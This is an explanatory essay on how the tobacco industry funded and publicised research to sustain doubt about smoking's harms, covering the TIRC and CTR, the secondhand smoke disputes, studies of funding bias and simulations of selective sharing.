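Hill and Knowlton ran the TIRC from day to day. Its executive director, W.T. Hoyt, came from the firm and had no scientific background. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the TIRC's offices were one floor below Hill and Knowlton's in the Empire State Building. A committee of industry lawyers watched for anything that might hurt the companies in a lawsuit, and the firm's staff attended the scientific advisers' meetings until 1964.

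A group of Hill and Knowlton executives and company scientists chose Clarence Cook Little as scientific director in 1954. Little was a biologist with the reputation that the Frank Statement had promised. He had founded a well-known research laboratory and been president of the University of Michigan. He also favoured the view that cancer depends largely on a person's inherited constitution, and at the press conference announcing his appointment he called himself "ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships".

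Little's associate director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that this put him in a position to pass on the sugar industry's methods. That is plausible, but it is an inference from his career.

The companies also chose the members of the Scientific Advisory Board, and nobody known to favour the smoking explanation sat on the first one. This kept out the researchers who knew the evidence best, since most of those who had run the big studies had drawn a conclusion from them. The companies could present the exclusion as neutrality, because a scientist who already blamed cigarettes had arguably prejudged the question, but Brandt says they invited sceptics to join. When Surgeon General Terry chose his own committee in 1962, he passed over people who had publicly taken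 either side.

A board member who believed cigarettes were harmful would probably have caused trouble for the committee. They would have wanted to study cigarette smoke, and could have contradicted the committee's press statements with the authority of someone it had appointed.

Some board members or their institutions received grants. Two members, Richard Bing and Hans Meier, received money in every year they served. In 1977 even the president of American Tobacco complained that one person was acting as both scientific director and "quasi-grantee", which he thought hardly compatible with an objective programme.

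The TIRC became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in March 1964. Its last scientific director, the biochemist Harmon McAllister, defended its procedures in court. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, he described how a scientist got a grant:

1. The scientist sent in a short proposal. From about 1971, a few board members read these and encouraged or discouraged a full application.
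2. The board members scored each full application, sometimes with help from outside reviewers at universities. The scale ran from 1 to 3 from 1960 and from 1 to 5 from 1972, with 1 the best.
3. The scientific director funded the applications with the best average scores, occasionally preferring a slightly weaker one to keep a balance between fields.
4. The grant lasted a year, but the board expected most projects to run for three, and the scientist had only to show reasonable progress to renew it.

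McAllister said that this closely resembled the way the National Institutes of Health awarded grants, and he was probably right about the scoring. But reviewers can only rank the applications they receive, so they can pick the best of twenty proposals on viruses and heredity without anyone asking why so few concern cigarette smoke.

In 1959 Little listed the TIRC's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The next year he testified in a lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer and such a study would be a waste of time. The committee also funded no epidemiology, and Little turned down animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals.

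In 1957 Little wrote that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges against smoking. Researchers could not ethically experiment on people, and Little did not accept experiments on animals, so it is hard to see what evidence could have satisfied him.

British scientists on the industry's side who toured American laboratories in 1958 recorded the view that almost none of the projects the advisory board supported related directly to smoking and lung cancer. A 1963 document from the industry's law firm Covington & Burling, quoted by TobaccoTactics, described most TIRC research as broad, basic work "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". These private remarks are better evidence than the testimony of either side's witness, because the people who made them had no reason to make the programme look irrelevant.

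The council's research later included some work on nicotine. But in a 1989 survey of CTR-funded scientists, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health. The vast majority of those surveyed believed that smoking causes a wide range of serious diseases.

Scientists took the council's money because grants are hard to get, and this one was easy to renew and came with the approval of a board of respected academics. It could also help a young scientist start a career. Grantees did not have to say anything about cigarettes in return. McAllister counted nearly 1,200 of them, and about 6,400 articles in which scientists acknowledged the council's support.

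### How the companies publicised the research

In April 1955 Hoyt described the TIRC's two purposes as research and public relations. He wanted the public to "look to the TIRC for answers rather than to others".

The companies publicised how much they spent on research, which came to more than $300 million over about forty years. The publicity helped them even before the research produced results, because spending millions to find out whether cigarettes were dangerous made them look responsible and implied that nobody knew yet. When Reynolds advertised in 1985 that the controversy over smoking was still open, it also mentioned its funding of independent research. Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials show that they valued the council mainly for public relations.

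The TIRC also gave journalists a second side to quote. News reports of a new study typically included the TIRC's comment that the findings were nothing new or were merely statistical. In November 1959, Surgeon General Burney published an article naming smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill and Knowlton learned what the article said before it appeared and had statements ready from Little and the president of the Tobacco Institute. Newspapers used the industry's comments in their stories. Little complained that Burney had relied almost entirely on old statistical studies, although Burney had also reviewed animal experiments and changes in smokers' lung tissue.

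Brandt argues that such statements made a small group of sceptics seem equal in number and importance to the scientists who disagreed with them. He accepts that some of the early scepticism was genuine, but thinks the industry prolonged it after most researchers had changed their minds.

By 1956 many executives wanted a more aggressive campaign, but the Scientific Advisory Board, which evidently had some independence, strongly opposed taking part. Carl Thompson, of Hill and Knowlton, also warned that a "flamboyant campaign" would alienate moderates. The companies therefore set up the Tobacco Institute in 1958 to handle lobbying and combative publicity. One of the institute's lawyers explained that a separate body would keep Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The lawyers particularly liked this idea because they saw him as a possible witness and did not want him making public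 statements that opponents could use against him in court.

### The lawyers' projects

Some research money bypassed the Scientific Advisory Board. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) gives the government's account of how these "special projects" worked. The companies' lawyers recommended a project, the companies approved it, and the lawyers helped administer it through the CTR. The lawyers reported on it to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the industry's lawyers. Other payments went through accounts the lawyers controlled, and the same scientist often received money from more than one source.

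The special projects had a different purpose from the ordinary grants. Kessler discussed them in her 2006 ruling alongside "witness development", the industry's search for scientists who could testify for it. In a separate case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) considered 305 documents about special projects and repeated an earlier finding that the companies had chosen the projects to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry".

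Lawyers could also help keep results private. Opponents in a lawsuit could demand a company laboratory's reports, but clients can withhold confidential communications seeking legal advice, and lawyers can usually withhold material they prepare for a case. So if a lawyer commissioned a study, the company could argue that the letters and reports about it were part of its legal defence.

This arrangement let the company see a study's results before deciding what to do with them. The scientist could publish favourable results or describe them to a jury, while an unfavourable report could stay in a law firm's files, where opponents were unlikely to learn that it existed. The companies eventually lost many of these claims in Minnesota, but contesting each document took time and money, which few sick smokers had.

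### The 1969 memorandum

The best-known description of the strategy is the line "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 Brown & Williamson memorandum. The memorandum described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and as a way to establish a controversy. The company could go no further than doubt because it had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people.

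The memorandum was a publicity proposal written fifteen years after the TIRC began, so it cannot show why the committee chose particular grants. In their defence, the companies cited its advice to stick to well-documented facts. That advice is compatible with the aim of creating doubt, since people can create a great deal of doubt by repeating only the facts that suit them.

Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, described the same approach in 1972. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He considered this successful in court and in politics, but thought the public needed something else to believe. The two alternatives he suggested were that smokers differ from non-smokers in their constitution and that the diseases blamed on smoking have many causes.

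### Four techniques

Philosophers of science have since named several ways a company can mislead people with honest research. Kessler found that the cigarette companies committed fraud in what they told the public, but none of these techniques requires a scientist to invent or alter data.

Selective sharing means publicising only those genuine independent findings that favour one side. Joseph Berkson had described the bias in hospital studies in 1946, years before the TIRC existed, and he formed his doubts about the smoking research independently. The industry repeatedly publicised his and Fisher's criticisms, although other researchers had answered them. Both men later became paid consultants to the industry, which was then no longer sharing only independent opinions.

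The TIRC published *Tobacco and Health* for doctors and dentists three times a year, and its circulation eventually exceeded 500,000. One issue reported on a paper given to a medical association, according to which people who smoked more than average could have lower-than-average death rates. The committee was much more critical of the major studies that had found the opposite. A doctor who read little else about smoking could have been misled even if every summary was accurate.

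In biased production, a company carries out or pays for studies and publishes only the favourable results. Reynolds came close to this when it published other findings but withheld much of the kind of data Rodgman produced on cigarette smoke. The lawyers' projects gave the companies another chance to select results this way. The ordinary CTR grants are a weaker example because grantees published thousands of papers.

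A company can also influence research without touching the results, by funding scientists whose honest methods already tend to suit it. This is called industrial selection, and the choice of Little is an example. He already emphasised heredity and demanded an unusually high standard of proof, so nobody needed to tell him to. Since such a scientist is sincere, an investigator who looks for bribes or altered data will find nothing. The bias comes from the decision to give a budget and a public platform to this scientist rather than to an equally honest colleague with different views.

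Distraction research is sound work that a company funds because it draws attention to other causes of harm. Most of Little's list fits. Heredity, hormones and infections do affect who gets cancer, so scientists who studied them could make real discoveries. Each discovery also gave the industry another factor to mention when asked about cigarettes. Little told readers that "literally hundreds of studies" had shown a possible role for multiple factors in lung cancer. This was no argument against smoking as a cause, because one of a disease's several causes can still account for most cases.

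The techniques overlapped. A grant to a sceptical geneticist could be both industrial selection and distraction research, and the TIRC could then share the results selectively. All of this was expensive, so industries are more likely than public health groups to have the resources for it, as the European Environment Agency points out.

### If the science was good, why was it a problem?

The companies' best defence of the CTR is that it paid for excellent research. McAllister testified that its grantees included seven Nobel laureates and at least 35 members of the National Academy of Sciences. One grantee, Baruj Benacerraf, studied molecules on the surface of cells that help the immune system recognise those cells. Another, Harold Varmus, who later directed the National Institutes of Health, studied genes that can turn healthy cells cancerous. A front organisation with no interest in science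 would probably not have supported such people.

The list of Nobel winners makes the council's achievements look greater than they were. Five of the seven had made their main discoveries before the council funded them. Stanley Cohen, for example, received funding from 1987, the year after he won the prize. More than half of the articles by CTR grantees also acknowledged support from government agencies or public health organisations, so the council's money might not have been needed for much of the work. Still, McAllister was right that much of the research was good.

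The quality of the research also made it useful to the companies. They had hired Hill because the public would not trust their own word, and second-rate scientists would have given them little credibility. Eminent grantees made the council look like a serious attempt to find the truth. Most of them thought smoking was harmful, but this made no difference because the council spoke for the programme, and in more than four decades it never acknowledged that smoking had been proved to cause cancer.

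Good research on how cancer begins was also unlikely to threaten cigarette sales soon. Doctors can know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing which molecules are involved. Basic research eventually helped explain how smoking harms the body. McAllister said that Ferid Murad's council-funded work on nitric oxide, for instance, had helped scientists understand its possible role in heart disease. But discoveries like this took decades, and in the meantime the industry could truthfully say that scientists had more to learn.

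Austin Bradford Hill, who had run the London hospital study with Doll, answered that argument in 1965. He accepted that new knowledge might overturn any scientific work, but said this did not give people "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

By funding the research themselves, the companies could choose the director, draft the press statements and decide which questions counted as research into smoking and health. The same experiments would have been much less useful to them if the National Cancer Institute had awarded the grants. Kessler concluded that the TIRC was "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" built on the premise of independent research.

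The companies agreed to dissolve the council as part of their 1998 settlement with the states, and it stopped funding research in 1999. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler's ruling also banned the companies from re-creating the council in another form.

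## Does industry funding change what studies conclude?

The CTR's grants are a poor test because so few concerned the harms of smoking. Research on secondhand smoke is a better one. From the 1980s on, authors with and without tobacco funding reviewed the same evidence and came to very different conclusions.

### Hirayama's study of smokers' wives

The dispute began with Hirayama's *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (1981), a cohort study from Japan. Starting in 1965, interviewers questioned 265,118 people aged 40 and over in 29 health districts, more than 90% of residents that age. They asked husbands and wives separately about smoking, so Takeshi Hirayama could identify 91,540 married women who did not smoke and group them by how much their husbands smoked. Over 14 years, 174 of these women died of lung cancer. The rates in the table are adjusted for age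 and occupation.

| Husband's smoking | Wives' deaths from lung cancer | Deaths per 100,000 wives a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never or occasionally | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Formerly, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more cigarettes a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

Hirayama found no clear sign that smokers' wives died more often of other diseases, or that drinkers' wives got more lung cancer. One might expect either result if smokers' wives simply lived less healthily.

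Most later researchers found a smaller increase. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (Hackshaw, Law and Wald, 1997) pooled the studies and estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 24%. A risk this small leaves much more room for honest doubt than the ninefold risk from smoking. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden factor could explain a 24% increase only if it were at least 1.24 times as common among smokers' wives as among other wives, and many differences in diet or income are that large.

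The *BMJ* editorial *Effect of passive smoking on health* notes that small risks also require very large studies. In 1986 Peter Lee, a British statistician who consulted for the tobacco industry, published a study with only 47 married non-smoking lung cancer patients. The relative risk was 1.1, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.4, so the result fitted both no effect and a doubling of the risk. In *Passive smoking* (1986), Peto and Doll complained that *The Times* had reported it under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". In a follow-up letter, *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), they estimated the true increase at between 20% and 50%. Lee and his co-authors had calculated about 30% from all the published studies, but they disagreed with Peto and Doll about what caused the increase.

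Lee thought much of the increase in risk came from women who smoked but said they did not. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so more of these women would be among smokers' wives, raising that group's cancer rate. Suppose secondhand smoke is harmless and smoking multiplies a woman's risk by 3.8, as Hirayama found. If 5% of smokers' wives who say they don't smoke actually do, compared with 1% of other wives, the smokers' wives will appear to have an 11% higher risk. That would account for a good part of a 24% increase. But Hirayama found an overall increase of about 80% from passive smoking. To explain that, about 29% of the smokers' wives would have had to smoke secretly, even if none of the other wives did.

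### Consultants and the Environmental Protection Agency

The American tobacco industry commissioned the statistician Nathan Mantel to criticise Hirayama's study, then used the critique in advertisements that reached an estimated 80% of the population. Ong and Glantz, in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*, quote a July 1981 company memorandum recording that the industry's own scientists thought Hirayama was right. They also say the controversy drew other epidemiologists to the question. By 1986 there were 13 studies, and the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

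The companies also built an international network of consultants. According to notes of a 1988 meeting in London, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries to review the literature or do research that would "keep the controversy alive". *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) traces the payments behind some of the resulting criticism. After *Circulation* published a 1991 paper on secondhand smoke and heart disease by Stanton Glantz and William Parmley, the journal printed three critical letters. All three came from the industry, but only one disclosed this. The Tobacco Institute paid another consultant $3,867 for a letter that the journal rejected. Glantz co-wrote both the criticized paper and this history, but he and Landman relied on the industry's own invoices and correspondence.

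Tobacco companies had the most to fear from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because employers and local governments were likely to ban indoor smoking if the agency called secondhand smoke a carcinogen. *The tobacco industry's political efforts to derail the EPA report on ETS* (Muggli, Hurt and Repace, 2004) describes three strategies. The industry lobbied the White House to order new standards for risk assessments, and it tried to have the subject transferred to the workplace safety agency. It also worked with Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, who accused the EPA of improper procedures, and his pressure succeeded.

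The EPA released its final report in December 1992, after a delay that Landman and Glantz put at two and a half years. A BMJ news item puts the delay at more than a decade, which makes sense only if that figure includes the lawsuit that followed. An internal Philip Morris plan listed discrediting the report among its objectives.

Some of the criticism was fair. Bero accepts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the EPA improved the report by revising its draft in response to valid comments. Critics also objected that the agency had used a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, which made it easier to call a small effect significant. A federal judge struck down the lung cancer findings in 1998. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2002 because it held that courts could not review this kind of report, so it did not rule on the science.

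### Barnes and Bero's count

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured how closely reviews' conclusions were associated with their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. They studied reviews because doctors and policymakers often read them instead of the original research. They searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings and found 106 English-language reviews published from 1980 to 1995.

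Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review using a written protocol. They did not know who had written the reviews or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified each review's conclusion. An author counted as tied to the industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio was 88.4, with a plausible range of 16.4 to 476.5. Bero later wrote that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco funding, but this misreads the odds ratio, which greatly exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. Going by the percentages,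 authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

None of the other factors clearly predicted the conclusion. But the plausible odds ratios for quality ranged from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study was too small to show that quality made no difference.

A later count was even more lopsided. In 2017 Clayton Velicer, Gideon St. Helen and Stanton Glantz examined 52 papers on tobacco or nicotine that the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* had published between January 2013 and June 2015. Fifty had authors with industry ties. Of these, 38 reached conclusions that favoured the industry, and none reached an unfavourable one. The two papers without such ties both reached unfavourable conclusions. Two papers are too few for a useful comparison, but it is striking that nearly all the journal's papers on the subject had authors with industry ties.

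### Evidence from drug trials

Researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship most thoroughly in trials of drugs and medical devices. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on the subject in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did about as well on standard measures of quality, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment, so a reader who checked only the methods would probably have missed the difference.

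In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Tamar Oostrom compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies test better drugs. A drug appeared 0.15 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Differences in trial design and patients explained little of this gap, while the failure to publish unfavourable trials explained much more.

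The correlation between funding and conclusions is far stronger for tobacco than for drugs, but even a very strong correlation cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 honest scientists review the evidence and 13 conclude that secondhand smoke is harmless. A company then funds ten of the 13 and nobody else. All of the funded scientists now find no harm, compared with 3 of the other 90, although nobody has changed their conclusion. Readers can reasonably give little weight to a funded review's conclusion alone, since it was predictable. Finding out whether the conclusion is wrong, or how the funding contributed to it, requires examining how the research was done.

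### Four ways funding can affect the literature

Sometimes the sponsor interferes directly. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* uses company documents to reconstruct a Japanese project that the industry designed to answer Hirayama's study. Two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, were supposed to be its principal investigators. Chris Proctor of British American Tobacco was to direct it "behind-the-scenes", and the law firm Covington & Burling received $30,000 to manage it. The first draft named only the Japanese scientists as authors, but from the third draft on, the only named author was Peter Lee.

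The published paper reported that urine tests had identified 22 women as smokers, though they said they had never smoked, and it concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". Yano, who had kept the original data, later said that Lee had left out results that did not support this argument. According to Bero, the full data change the conclusion.

A sponsor can also fund research on questions that serve its interests. Three cigarette companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed some of its projects, and 70% of those concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Company executives chose others, and almost two-thirds of those concerned secondhand smoke. Most of these secondhand smoke projects measured how much smoke people breathed rather than whether it made them ill. This focus suited the industry's argument that exposure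 was too low to matter.

One study of this kind compared exposure to tobacco smoke at work and at home in 16 American cities. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, traced the study's purpose to the industry's campaign against workplace smoking restrictions. In a later reply, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007), they explained that the study had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which lowered the average exposure at work. They estimated from their own analysis of the data that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers.

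Sponsors can also shape the evidence by choosing which results to publish. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and company executives decided which of its results to release. The laboratory found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish this. The industry meanwhile accused other researchers of publication bias, arguing that studies finding no effect tended to go unpublished. Bero calls the argument invalid because about a fifth of the published papers had no statistically significant result. But that proportion shows only that some such studies are published, and when Bero interviewed researchers, she found that these studies took about two years longer to come out.

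Finally, there is industrial selection, the choice of researcher. The best-known example from this dispute is a study that the American Cancer Society began.

### Enstrom and Kabat

In May 2003 the *BMJ* published a paper by James Enstrom, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Geoffrey Kabat. From 1960 to 1998, their study followed 35,561 Californians who had never smoked, and it compared those married to smokers with those married to people who had never smoked. Women married to smokers had a relative risk of 0.99 for death from lung cancer and 1.01 for death from coronary heart disease. Enstrom and Kabat concluded that the effects of secondhand smoke on both diseases "may be considerably weaker than generally believed".

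The cancer society had collected the data and paid for the early follow-up. A University of California programme funded by a cigarette tax supported the work from 1991 to 1997, then refused to renew its grant. The Center for Indoor Air Research paid for the rest. The *BMJ* paper disclosed all this in detail. In Quillette's *dogmatism data and public health* (2023), Kabat recalls finding no clear link in an earlier study, though he drew no conclusion because it had so few cases. According to the *BMJ* paper, he received no tobacco money until 2002. Industrial selection seems a better explanation for the centre's support than interference.

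The cancer society condemned the paper as a "Tobacco Industry Study" and said it could not distinguish people who had been exposed to other people's smoke from those who had not. The society argued that smoke was so common in 1959 that even people married to non-smokers breathed it. Enstrom (2007), in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, called this absolutely false. Among people in his 1999 survey who had never smoked and whose spouses had never smoked, 61.7% of the women and 43.5% of the men reported no regular exposure.

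These figures partly support his critics, because they mean that 38% of the women in the comparison group, and more than half of the men, had been regularly exposed. If secondhand smoke raised the risk by 30% and affected all exposed women equally, having those women in the comparison group would alone shrink the apparent increase to about 17%. The survey also relied on people who were still alive to describe their exposure forty years after the study began.

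The lung cancer result challenged the consensus less than either side suggested. For women, the plausible range for the relative risk was 0.72 to 1.37, which includes the 24% increase from the pooled studies. The heart disease result was more precise and harder to reconcile with the usual estimate of about a 25% increase in risk. Enstrom and Kabat later pooled the American studies and estimated the increase in heart disease risk at about 5%.

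Enstrom also found a problem in the other side's evidence. A 1997 paper using the cancer society's data reported a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.9 for women whose husbands smoked, or had smoked, at least 40 cigarettes a day. The dissertation the paper was based on gave 0.9 for women whose husbands still smoked that much. The lower figure came from only two deaths, so it is weak evidence of safety, but Enstrom was right that readers of the paper could not have known about it. He was less convincing when he compared his opponents to Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories of heredity had the backing of the Soviet state, since the *BMJ* had printed Enstrom's paper and its editor defended the decision.

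### Disclosure and refusal

Most medical journals now require authors to declare conflicts of interest, such as recent funding or employment. Disclosure lets readers treat a paper with suitable caution, but it depends on authors being honest. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, pointed out that Lee had written a book on secondhand smoke without mentioning his consultancy. Even an honest declaration can leave out important facts. Lee's paper on Japanese wives acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry", but readers did not learn that a company scientist and a law firm had helped to run the project.

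Some journals refuse research funded by tobacco companies, including several *PLoS* journals and, since 2013, the *BMJ*. The *Journal of Epidemiology* adopted the same policy, which Iso, Matsuo and colleagues justified in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (2018) by the duty of Japan's epidemiologists to prevent illness from tobacco. This argument against helping the industry would apply even if every paper it funded were accurate. The argument about reliability is that reviewers see only the finished manuscript, so they cannot check which studies the company left unpublished or which scientists it declined to fund.

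Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* in 2003, replied that it would be "antiscience to suppress systematically one source of research". Who paid for a calculation does not determine whether it is correct. Bans may also push papers into friendlier journals or encourage companies to submit through third parties, which *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports some have done. In 2007 an assembly of University of California academics voted 44 to 5 against banning tobacco money, citing academic freedom.

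Industry sponsorship is a good reason to examine a paper more closely and to ask what else the company funded, but a poor reason to reject a particular result. Journal editors face a different decision from readers, because publication in a respected journal gives a paper credibility that the companies have long sought.

### Tobacco money in science today

Tobacco companies still fund a good deal of research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* counts 413 papers with tobacco funding in 2021, up from 166 in 2009. China's state tobacco company paid for more than a third of the tobacco-funded papers published since 2008, and most were in fields such as chemistry, with few on health. The search used company names, so it would have missed money that passed through a foundation with a neutral name.

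The largest foundation of this kind is shrinking. Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 with close to $1 billion. In 2023 the foundation announced that it would take no more tobacco money, and it has since become Global Action to End Smoking. *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026), an analysis by the campaign group Expose Tobacco, reports that the organization's income still comes mainly from returns on the original money. The organization made 38 grants in 2025, compared with 60 in 2022, and raised only $5,821 in new contributions.

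Universities remain divided over such funding. Urai (2026), in *Academic collaborations and public health*, notes that many academics see tobacco money as incompatible with public health, while many universities accept fossil fuel money for work on the energy transition. Some universities still take tobacco money. In September 2026, 73 organisations and 11 academics signed Cancer Patients Europe's *Request to End All Funding from the Tobacco and Nicotine Industry* (2026), which asks the University of Extremadura in Spain to stop accepting Philip Morris International's money for a research chair on cardiovascular risk. The signatories argue that a World Health Organization treaty obliges public universities to protect health policy from the industry, and that academic freedom does not remove this duty.

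## How can accurate studies leave people with a false belief?

When an effect is small, some honest studies of it will point the wrong way by chance. A company can mislead people by publicising those studies and ignoring the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used computer simulations to test how well this works on listeners who reason correctly from everything they hear.

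### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

The scientists in the model choose between two options, such as an old drug and a new one. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, those who think it is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old drug and learn nothing from it, because they already know how often it works. All the scientists then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new drug or everyone is more than 99% sure that it is better. The economists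 Bala and Goyal devised this framework in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science.

Weatherall and colleagues added policy makers and a propagandist to the model. The policy makers do no research and only listen to some or all of the scientists. They start out giving the new drug less than a 50% chance of being better. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only those that favour the old drug, but never alters a result or influences the scientists. In the tobacco case, the view that the new drug is better stands for the view that smoking is harmful.

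### A worked example

Suppose each study has ten patients, and the new drug works 55% of the time if it is better than the old one and 45% of the time if it is worse. A success is about 1.22 times (0.55/0.45) as likely if the drug is better as if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply the odds that the drug is better by 1.22 for every success and divide them by 1.22 for every failure. A study with seven successes and three failures has four more successes than failures, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.2 (1.22⁴). A study with three successes and seven failures divides them by the same factor.

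If the new drug is better, about 50% of the studies will have more successes than failures, 23% will be tied and 26% will have more failures than successes. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, or one net success. Twenty typical studies together have 20 net successes, which multiply the odds that the new drug is better by about 55.

About five of those twenty studies point to the wrong conclusion, with an average of three more failures than successes. If the propagandist repeats them to a policy maker who has already heard all twenty, the repeats cancel almost 16 of the 20 net successes, so the odds rise only about 2.3-fold. If the policy maker hears just ten of the studies directly, the same 16 net failures outweigh the ten net successes, and the odds fall.

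| What the policy maker hears | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the new drug is better, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 55 | 95% |
| All 20, and the wrong-leaning ones again | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 of the 20 studies | 7.4 | 71% |
| 10 of the 20, and every wrong-leaning one from the propagandist | 0.3 | 9% |

The policy maker in the last row hears only real results and applies Bayes' rule to each, but ends up much further from the truth than before. These figures describe a typical set of studies, and any particular set may differ a good deal. Even with no propagandist, twenty studies together would favor the wrong conclusion about 7% of the time.

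### What the simulations found

Weatherall and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times for each combination of settings and looked at what the policy makers believed once the scientists had agreed on the truth. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs were only slightly behind the scientists'. With one, the policy makers often became nearly certain that the worse option was better.

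Policy makers were harder to mislead if they listened to more of the scientists, if the better option was better by a wide margin, or if the studies were large. The last two conditions both leave the propagandist with fewer wrong-leaning results to share. With a success rate of 55%, about 26% of ten-patient studies lean the wrong way, compared with 13% of hundred-patient studies and fewer than 0.1% of thousand-patient studies.

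More research does not always help. If policy makers have time to listen to only a fixed number of scientists, a larger field gives the propagandist more material and may not benefit the policy makers at all. Suppose the field in the example produces forty studies instead of twenty, and the policy maker still hears ten directly. The odds then fall to about an eightieth of their starting value, instead of a third.

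A long scientific debate can be harmful for a similar reason. Zollman had found that communities of scientists often do better when they share results slowly, because this makes them less likely to settle on a wrong answer after a run of bad luck. But while scientists debate, the propagandist keeps finding results to share. If those results outweigh what policy makers hear from scientists, each extra round makes the policy makers' beliefs less accurate.

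Weatherall and colleagues modelled biased production by letting a propagandist run studies with the same methods as everyone else but publish only those that favoured the worse option. The propagandist did best by dividing the work into the smallest possible studies. Suppose a company can afford to test 50 patients. If it runs one study of 50, there is only about a 20% chance that the result will lean the wrong way. If it runs five studies of ten and publishes the wrong-leaning ones, it will typically cut a listener's odds that the better option is in fact better by about 2.2-fold. If it treats each patient as a separate study and reports only the 22 or 23 failures, it will cut those odds about 90-fold.

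Nobody would take a study of one patient seriously, so the last figure shows only the direction of the effect. The effect is still a good reason to distrust a collection of small studies from one sponsor.

Having more independent scientists always helped policy makers under biased production, but not under selective sharing, where the propagandist used those scientists' results. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy for a company. In a large field working on a hard problem, independent scientists will produce misleading studies without the company paying for them, and readers cannot dismiss those studies as industry research.

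### Balanced reporting

A journalist who tries to be fair can have a similar effect. From 1949 to 1987, a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. In their model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source and reported one study from each side in every round. The policy makers still approached the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random, and balanced reporting never improved their beliefs.

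They still made progress because studies that favour the better drug tend to favour it more strongly than other studies favour the worse one. In the ten-patient example, the average study favouring the better drug has about 3.6 net successes, and the average study favouring the worse drug has about three net failures. A balanced pair, with one of each, therefore raises the odds by only about 11%, compared with about 49% for two studies chosen at random.

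Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, show how giving two sides equal coverage can distort an average. Suppose a fifth of all studies estimate some quantity at 9 and the rest estimate it at 4, so the average is 5. One advocate wants people to believe a high number and presents only 9s, while the other presents only 4s. An audience that sees equal numbers of each and averages them gets 6.5.

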